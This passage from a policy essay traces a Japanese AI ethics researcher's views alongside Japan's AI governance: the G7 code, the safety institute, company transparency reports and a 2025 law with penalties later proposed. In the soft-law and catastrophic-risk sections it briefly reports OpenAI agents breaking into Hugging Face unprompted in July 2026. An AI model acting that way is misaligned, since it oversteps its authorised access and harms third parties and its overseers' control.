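The council summarised the Future of Life Institute's letter in an annex on foreign debates. In the main text, it proposed that experts track future risks and take part in international discussion. It did not discuss whether people might lose control of advanced AI.

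### Ema's public remarks in 2023

Ema joined a pianist, two professional Go players and an AI researcher at a roundtable that Tokyo College recorded in June 2023. The University of Tokyo's *Go, music and AI* (2023) condenses the discussion. Ema said that people's literacy had not kept pace with the technology, and that society needed time to reach a consensus and then write laws and guidelines based on it. She also feared a divide between people who could use AI and people who could not.

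When the group discussed whether AI is creative, she objected to making AI the subject of the sentence. She said that "AI is only a tool" and that people decide how to use it and are ultimately accountable. In her view, declaring that AI is creative makes people fear for human dignity and existence.

Ema is applying her position from before ChatGPT to a new product. The position fits her concern about manipulation and dependence, because a company chooses how its chatbot talks to people and can be held accountable for that choice. It fits less well with the fear that an advanced system might pursue a goal its developers did not intend. Holding the developers accountable would be right in that case, but it would not stop the system. But Ema was talking about music and Go, so it would be unfair to treat the remark as her answer to that problem.

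In October 2023 she moderated a session on generative AI at the UN's Internet Governance Forum. Digital Watch's *OPENING SESSION* (2023), a machine-generated summary, attributes to her the opinions that transparency builds trust, that countries should frame their responses to suit their own cultures and laws, and that organisations should cooperate. These opinions agree with her earlier writing, but they add little evidence of her own views because she may have been restating other people's points or putting questions to the panel.

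### From the Hiroshima AI Process to company guidelines

The session was mainly about the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7's digital ministers had agreed in April 2023 to set up talks on generative AI, and the G7 leaders gave the talks this name at their May summit and asked for results by the end of the year. Japan's communications minister, Junji Suzuki, said at the forum that the G7 wanted developers to publish the results of safety assessments and the limits of their models, handle training data properly, and invest in watermarks and other ways of identifying AI-generated content.

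By the end of 2023 the G7 had agreed on voluntary guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct. In the code, the governments asked developers of advanced AI to look for dangers such as models that copy themselves or help people make biological or nuclear weapons. Catastrophic risk was therefore part of Japan's diplomacy within months of the council's paper.

Japanese officials worked on domestic guidelines at the same time. Chizuru Suga, the METI official in charge of digital policy, described the drafting at an April 2024 roundtable, published as the Japan Economic Foundation's *Is AI a Friend or Foe of Humans?* (2024). METI and the communications ministry merged their guidelines, drawing on the G7 talks and a mailing list of more than 100 experts. They brought a draft to the AI Strategy Council at the end of 2023, took public comments and published the AI Guidelines for Business in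 April 2024. The part for companies that handle advanced AI includes the Hiroshima principles, so Japanese firms received the G7's advice through a document they already had reason to follow.

Matsuo, the council's chair, was not sure that advice would be enough. In an undated paper on the council's next tasks, *AI戦略会議の今後の課題（案）*, he asked it to consider how to make companies follow the guidelines, possibly through legislation. He also raised the need for an international framework on the safety of the most advanced models. These proposals were his, not Ema's.

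### The Japan AI Safety Institute

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in late 2023. The Japanese government opened Japan AISI in February 2024 to work on methods for evaluating AI safety and serve as their counterpart. Its executive director, Akiko Murakami, told the Japan Economic Foundation that the institute would help ministries unify their guidelines and pass on foreign developments to Japanese companies. She personally preferred guidelines to a law, because officials can update them as technology changes.

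The host of that roundtable also asked about the "technological singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Matsuo thought this was a poor place to start and talked about industrial productivity instead. Murakami accepted a future risk but saw more advantages than disadvantages for companies at that stage. If Ema gave catastrophic risk a low priority in these years, that was in line with mainstream Japanese policy.

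Japan AISI's main publications are guides for companies on testing their own systems. In September 2024 it issued one on evaluating AI safety and another on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It revised both in March 2025. The evaluation guide covers six qualities: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency.

The institute had concentrated on AI's direct effects on users until October 2025, when it published *AIセーフティに関する具体的な影響の調査報告書*, a study of AI's wider effects on society. Its contractor reviewed about 50 documents, chose twelve topics and interviewed ten organisations. The first topic is excessive trust in generative AI. The cases include a Belgian man who killed himself after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot. The study also cites a survey in which about 65 percent of 1,000 people said they could share their feelings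 with AI. Individual cases cannot establish how often chatbots cause such harm. Ema had raised this kind of harm in May 2023, but the council had left it off its list.

Loss of human control is not among the twelve topics, partly because of how the documents were selected. About 70 percent were news reports, chosen to capture harm already under way, so the selection would rarely include disasters that have not happened yet.

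Ema's memo, working paper and public remarks all date from before the institute opened and before the ministries published the final guidelines, so they cannot show what she thought of either.

### Ema's answers as of spring 2024

| Question | Ema's answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk? | False information, and people failing to take responsibility for how they use AI | Restated |
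| | Copyright, emotional manipulation and dependence on conversational AI | New as stated priorities |
| Who should control it? | Developers, providers and users, each assessing their own risks | Restated |
| | Governance should also include incident response and redress | New |
| By how binding a rule? | Non-binding tools suit fast-changing technology, and laws can follow social consensus | Restated preference for flexible rules; her view of a Japanese AI statute is unknown |
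| What weight does catastrophic risk deserve? | She left it out of the May 2023 memo and did not address it at the June roundtable | Unknown |

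## Ema's position since 2024 on binding law, safety and international governance

Since spring 2024, Ema has worked mainly on getting AI companies to publish what they do about risk. When the G7 agreed on its voluntary code for developers of advanced AI in 2023, there was no way to see who followed it. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework, a questionnaire in which developers describe how they apply the code. Ema has since interviewed companies that answered it, co-written a handbook for companies that might answer it, and presented the findings to officials in Japan and abroad.

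### Voluntary reporting by companies

The questionnaire has 39 questions in seven areas, including risk assessment, security, incident management and AI safety research. Companies choose whether to take part and how much to disclose, and the OECD publishes their answers without assessing them.

Ema explained her support for this approach in a Tokyo talk on 27 November 2025, which the University of Tokyo's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (2026) summarises. She contrasted the framework with hard law, which prescribes the content and format of a disclosure. Under the framework, a company can mark a question "not applicable" or say that it has not yet dealt with the matter. She wanted companies with incomplete arrangements to report anyway and improve each year. She considered a transparency report necessary for trust but not sufficient.

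The talk was based on a working paper by Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*. They interviewed 11 of the 19 organisations that had reported by April 2025, among them OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. One company had submitted about 10 pages and another about 60, partly because companies wrote for different readers, such as regulators, customers or the public. When the researchers showed a sample ranking at a meeting in June, some participants objected strongly. Ema and her colleagues concluded that simple scores could discourage companies from reporting, and that external audits might work better through a separate mechanism.

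That may be true, but these interviews are weak evidence for it. All eleven companies had volunteered, most interviewees had written their company's report, and companies generally dislike being ranked. Without scores or audits, a careless company can look as good as a careful one if its report is well written.

At the November event, Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC said that it had joined partly because it expected the framework to align with future Japanese policy. So the prospect of law may put some pressure on companies to report voluntarily. Naohiro Furukawa, who is in charge of AI governance at the AI company ABEJA and joined at Ema's invitation, said he found terms such as "unreasonable risk" hard to interpret. If he is unsure what they mean, readers will struggle to compare companies' answers about their most serious risks.

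Ema also presented this work to the international network of AI safety institutes at a side event in Vancouver in July 2025. Her slides with Kudo and Jitsuzumi, *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), list her under both the University of Tokyo and Japan AISI, the government's safety institute. So she had a formal connection with the institute by then, but her subject was still company reporting.

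### Advice to the expert panel

Ema's clearest recorded statement of what she wants from Japanese policy is in the Cabinet Office's summary of the new expert panel's first meeting, on 19 September 2025. The government was drafting its first national AI plan and wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Ema asked it to add the word "trustworthy". She argued that Japan had earned international trust by mediating between the American emphasis on innovation and the European emphasis on regulation, and should keep doing so.

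She also asked for the plan to include each individual's dignity, because AI can help people live independently and stay connected to society as well as relieve labour shortages. She warned that AI learns from existing social structures and could further disadvantage vulnerable people. She wanted teaching materials to help people use AI without depending on it, a milder version of the concern about dependence in her May 2023 memo.

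By November, a Cabinet Office official was speaking of "trustworthy AI" and the easiest country for AI in the same sentence. Ema had asked for this, but another panel member had also called for trustworthy AI, so Ema may not have been the reason.

Other members went further on some points. Yuko Harayama, who heads a support centre for the Global Partnership on AI in Tokyo, wanted early action to protect children from irreversible psychological effects. The law professor Naoto Ikegai wanted a specific code of conduct for developers of certain foundation models. The lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka suggested discussing third-party certification and a compensation fund. None of the published remarks, including Ema's, dealt with loss of human control.

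### Discrimination and the meaning of fairness

Ema's keynote slides for Japan's education ministry, *人工知能（AI）と私たちの社会*, are undated, but they list her as a member of a ministry committee that first met in July 2024. She explains that machine learning relies on the assumption that the future will resemble the past, so it reproduces existing discrimination. Her examples include facial recognition that works less well on darker-skinned women and a recruitment system that marked down applications containing words associated with women.

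Her main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether offenders will reoffend. Journalists called it unfair because, among people who did not reoffend, black people were more likely than white people to have been labelled high-risk. The developer called it fair because the program's predictions were about equally reliable for each race. The table uses invented figures for two groups of 100 people to show how both can be right.

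| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, reoffend | 30 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| Labelled low risk | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, do not reoffend | 40 (80%) | 64 (80%) |
| All who do not reoffend | 60 | 72 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 20 (33%) | 8 (11%) |

The labels are equally reliable in both groups, yet a person in Group A who does not reoffend is three times as likely to get the high-risk label. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program generally cannot satisfy both definitions of fairness. Ema concludes that society has to decide what is fair and then build that decision into the technology. This argument is stronger than her general claim from 2017 that people should choose their society first, because engineering alone cannot determine which definition of fairness to use.

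The slides also cover the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to predict before people use it widely, and that the technology is hard to control afterwards. People who fear losing control of AI make much the same argument for acting early. Ema uses the dilemma to ask what role and responsibility each person has. The slides don't mention catastrophic risk, but that is unsurprising in a talk for schools and is little evidence of her view of the danger.

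She also co-wrote Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues' *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (2025), a study of what laypeople in Nigeria, Germany and Japan thought about the future role of generative AI. In early 2025 she joined two panels at the Paris-Saclay Summit, one on surveillance, sovereignty and work and one on education and science in the digital age, though the organisers may have chosen those subjects.

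### The UN Advisory Body's report

The UN Advisory Body, which Ema joined in 2023, published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The members proposed classifying risks by who or what is vulnerable, from individuals and groups to societies, economies and the environment, rather than producing a single ranking by severity. This suits harms that vary with circumstances, since the same chatbot may be harmless to one user and dangerous to another. It is less helpful to a government deciding whether to prioritize preventing a rare disaster over reducing a common harm.

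The members recommended seven measures:

- an international scientific panel on AI
- a regular policy dialogue between governments
- an exchange for AI standards
- a network for training and capacity building
- a global fund for countries with few AI resources
- a framework for sharing and governing data
- a small AI office in the UN secretariat

They did not recommend an international agency with inspection powers, but left open the possibility of a stronger institution if the risks became more serious. Virginia Dignum, a fellow member, told her university that the report warned of a few companies and countries controlling AI development (Olsson, 2024, *Umeå researcher in new UN report on AI*).

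The scientific panel and the policy dialogue have made the most progress. Governments endorsed both at the UN's Summit of the Future that month, and the General Assembly established them in August 2025. The United Nations University's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* explains that the panel's job is to assess the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities every year. It can tell governments how serious a danger is but has no power to order the company responsible to stop.

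The vulnerability approach resembles Ema's own thinking about risk, but the report was written jointly, so it does not establish whether she would have preferred an agency.

### The military AI commission

The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which Ema joined in 2024, published *Responsible by Design* in September 2025. It gives governments non-binding guidance on the risks, opportunities and governance of military AI. As the title indicates, the commission wants responsibility built in from the design stage.

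At the expert panel that same month, Ema herself said Japan had not sufficiently discussed the security and military matters covered in the outline of its AI plan. She wanted an open debate among industry, government, academia and the public that would include people working in the field. Her remarks don't show which military uses she would forbid.

### Japan's move from guidelines to a law

The AI Strategy Council discussed legislation on 22 May 2024. Officials proposed using soft law as far as possible while considering binding rules for high-risk AI, and the members agreed, according to the Cabinet Office's *第9回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024). One speaker pointed out that people were arguing without having agreed on what "high risk" meant.

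Ema attended and probably supported the proposal, though the minutes again omit speakers' names. In the first round of discussion, the sixth speaker talked about the Council of Europe's new AI treaty and the shortage of Japanese people doing the practical work of international negotiation, subjects close to Ema's work. The members seem to have spoken in the same order in the second round, when the sixth speaker supported the proposal and wanted to combine soft law with incentives so that companies would see why it was worth following. This fits Ema's later interest in why companies report, but the attribution is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

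A separate study group began work in August 2024, and the government submitted a bill on 28 February 2025, according to Fukuoka's *AI新法を読み解く* (2025). Parliament passed the bill on 28 May, and it came fully into force on 1 September.

The AI law of 2025 has 28 articles and is mostly about promoting AI. It obliges the government to write a national plan and guidelines. According to the law firm One Asia Lawyers (2026), in *日本の AI 法制*, only Article 7 addresses companies in substance. It calls for them to cooperate with government measures. The law has no penalties, but the government can investigate harm and give companies guidance or advice. The details are in guidelines that the AI Strategy Headquarters adopted in December 2025 and in the AI Guidelines for Business, which the ministries last updated in March 2026.

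The government adopted its first national plan in December 2025 and revised it on 14 July 2026. In the June draft, the government warned of cyberattacks using advanced AI, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, and proposed working more closely with foreign agencies and developers, according to the Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* (2026). In the final version, the government also commits to continually reviewing its rules, including the AI law.

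The review soon led to tougher proposals. On 27 November 2026 the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill that would strengthen the state's authority, introduce penalties and require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks (Jiji Press, *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, 2026). The government seems to have OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Three days earlier, another panel began discussing who should pay when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for its user, buys the wrong thing (Jiji Press, *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability*, 2026).

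If parliament passes the bill, Japan will have some hard law on AI at least eighteen months after it chose a statute without penalties. Ema is on the expert panel, but Jiji Press does not report what she or any other member thinks of the penalties.

### Soft law against hard law

The best argument for soft law came at the council's meeting on 2 June 2025, when a member, probably the lawyer Atsushi Okada, defended the lack of penalties in the new law. He argued that officials become cautious about using strong powers in unclear cases, and that without the threat of punishment, officials and companies can raise problems early and investigate them together. For example, a company that finds its chatbot giving dangerous advice may be more willing to tell the ministry if doing so cannot lead to a fine.

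Shuo Wang and Hiromi Yokoyama note in a review of the AI law that Japanese companies also tend to follow official guidance, partly out of concern for their reputations. They think Japan's most urgent problem is what its ageing society loses by leaving AI unused, which penalties would not solve. KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* (2026) summarises their work.

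Wang and Yokoyama themselves make part of the case for hard law when they warn that voluntary compliance offers weak protection against rare events with severe effects. A company may gain every day from releasing models quickly, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. The proposed bill seems aimed at developers like those in San Francisco, and reputation may restrain them less than it restrains a Japanese manufacturer that deals with the same ministry for decades.

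The American legal scholar Danielle Citron wants companies to face strict legal liability. In *｢AI暴走論｣はAI企業が自社を免責するための詭弁だ* (2026), she argues that social media companies escaped responsibility while children came to harm, and that governments should not repeat the mistake with AI.

Binding rules can still fail to cover important incidents. MIT Technology Review's *AIエージェント暴走は誰の責任？* (2026) explains that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. American state laws require reports only of much graver incidents, such as those with more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The effect of Japan's bill will likewise depend on how it defines an advanced provider and an adequate precaution.

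The case for hard law is stronger for the few developers whose mistakes could harm people far beyond their customers, and the case for soft law is stronger for the thousands of businesses that only use AI. The two can coexist, and the government seems to be moving toward using both.

In her own statements, Ema favours soft law for company disclosure. She values flexibility, wants as many companies as possible to take part and worries that rankings would drive them away. This does not mean she opposes binding law. She told companies in November 2025 that voluntary reports could help them prepare for the AI law's transparency requirements, though reporting would not count as compliance. She has also organised a series of events on how Japanese companies should prepare for the EU's AI Act, and her website announced a sixth in December 2025. She did not say in any of these statements whether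 Japan should fine a developer that ignores a serious danger.

### Present harms against catastrophic risk

People who put present harms first often object to the way others talk about dangerous AI. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, the researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender (2026) argue that calling a model "rogue" shifts blame from the company to its product. They also argue that that summer's hacking incidents showed poor security, and that AI's mathematical results were less original than they looked. AI later settled several famous open problems that autumn, which undercuts their doubts about the mathematics. Their point about blame doesn't depend on those doubts, because OpenAI is responsible for what its agents did, however capable they were.

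But assigning blame does not make a system controllable, and fines and compensation cannot undo irreversible harm. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities, as Toyo Keizai Online's *｢われわれはAIモデルの能力向上ペースを減速させなければならない｣* (2026) reported in Japan. Some suspicion is fair because Amodei's company sells the technology and would have a say in any slowdown, but that does not justify dismissing the danger, particularly after agents attacked a real company without anyone telling them to.

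A person's position in one of the two disputes does not reliably predict their position in the other. Citron distrusts talk of AI running amok but wants strict law. Someone who fears catastrophe may also want strict law, or may prefer an international agreement because one country's law cannot bind developers elsewhere.

Ema would probably agree with Citron that companies must not hide behind their machines, since she insisted in 2023 that people are accountable for what AI does. But she has not drawn Citron's conclusion about liability. She has come closest to a view on slowing AI in the foreword to the handbook she wrote with colleagues. In it, she and her co-signatories wrote in November 2025 that society was asking for governance that lets people keep using AI responsibly, and was not asking anyone to stop the technology. This suggests little enthusiasm for a pause, but the foreword was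 addressed to companies writing transparency reports, ten months before Amodei's appeal, and a slowdown is a smaller step than a halt.

Her work on reporting touches on catastrophic risk indirectly, because the G7 code behind the questionnaire covers dangers such as models that copy themselves. In the 2025 working paper, Ema and colleagues mention AI agents as one of the new developments that the framework's loose definition of advanced AI can cover, but they do not discuss what would happen if people lost control of one. All of these statements predate the Hugging Face attack, so they cannot show whether it changed her mind.

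### Ema's answers as of late 2026

Ema's own statements run to November 2025, while government policy kept changing for another year.

| Question | Ema's own and co-signed words | Committees she sat on | Japanese government policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk? | Discrimination, loss of dignity and dependence on AI; military AI needs open debate | The UN body classified risks by who or what is vulnerable | Disinformation and violations of rights; since 2026, also cyberattacks using advanced models |
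| Who should control it, and by how binding a rule? | Companies should report voluntarily and improve each year, with any audits kept separate; no stated view on penalties | The UN body recommended a scientific panel and a dialogue without powers to enforce rules | A law without penalties, which the government now plans to amend to add them |
| What weight does catastrophic risk deserve? | No stated view on loss of control; a foreword that rejects stopping the technology | The UN body left room for a stronger institution if risks grew | Growing attention to severe misuse, especially cyberattacks |
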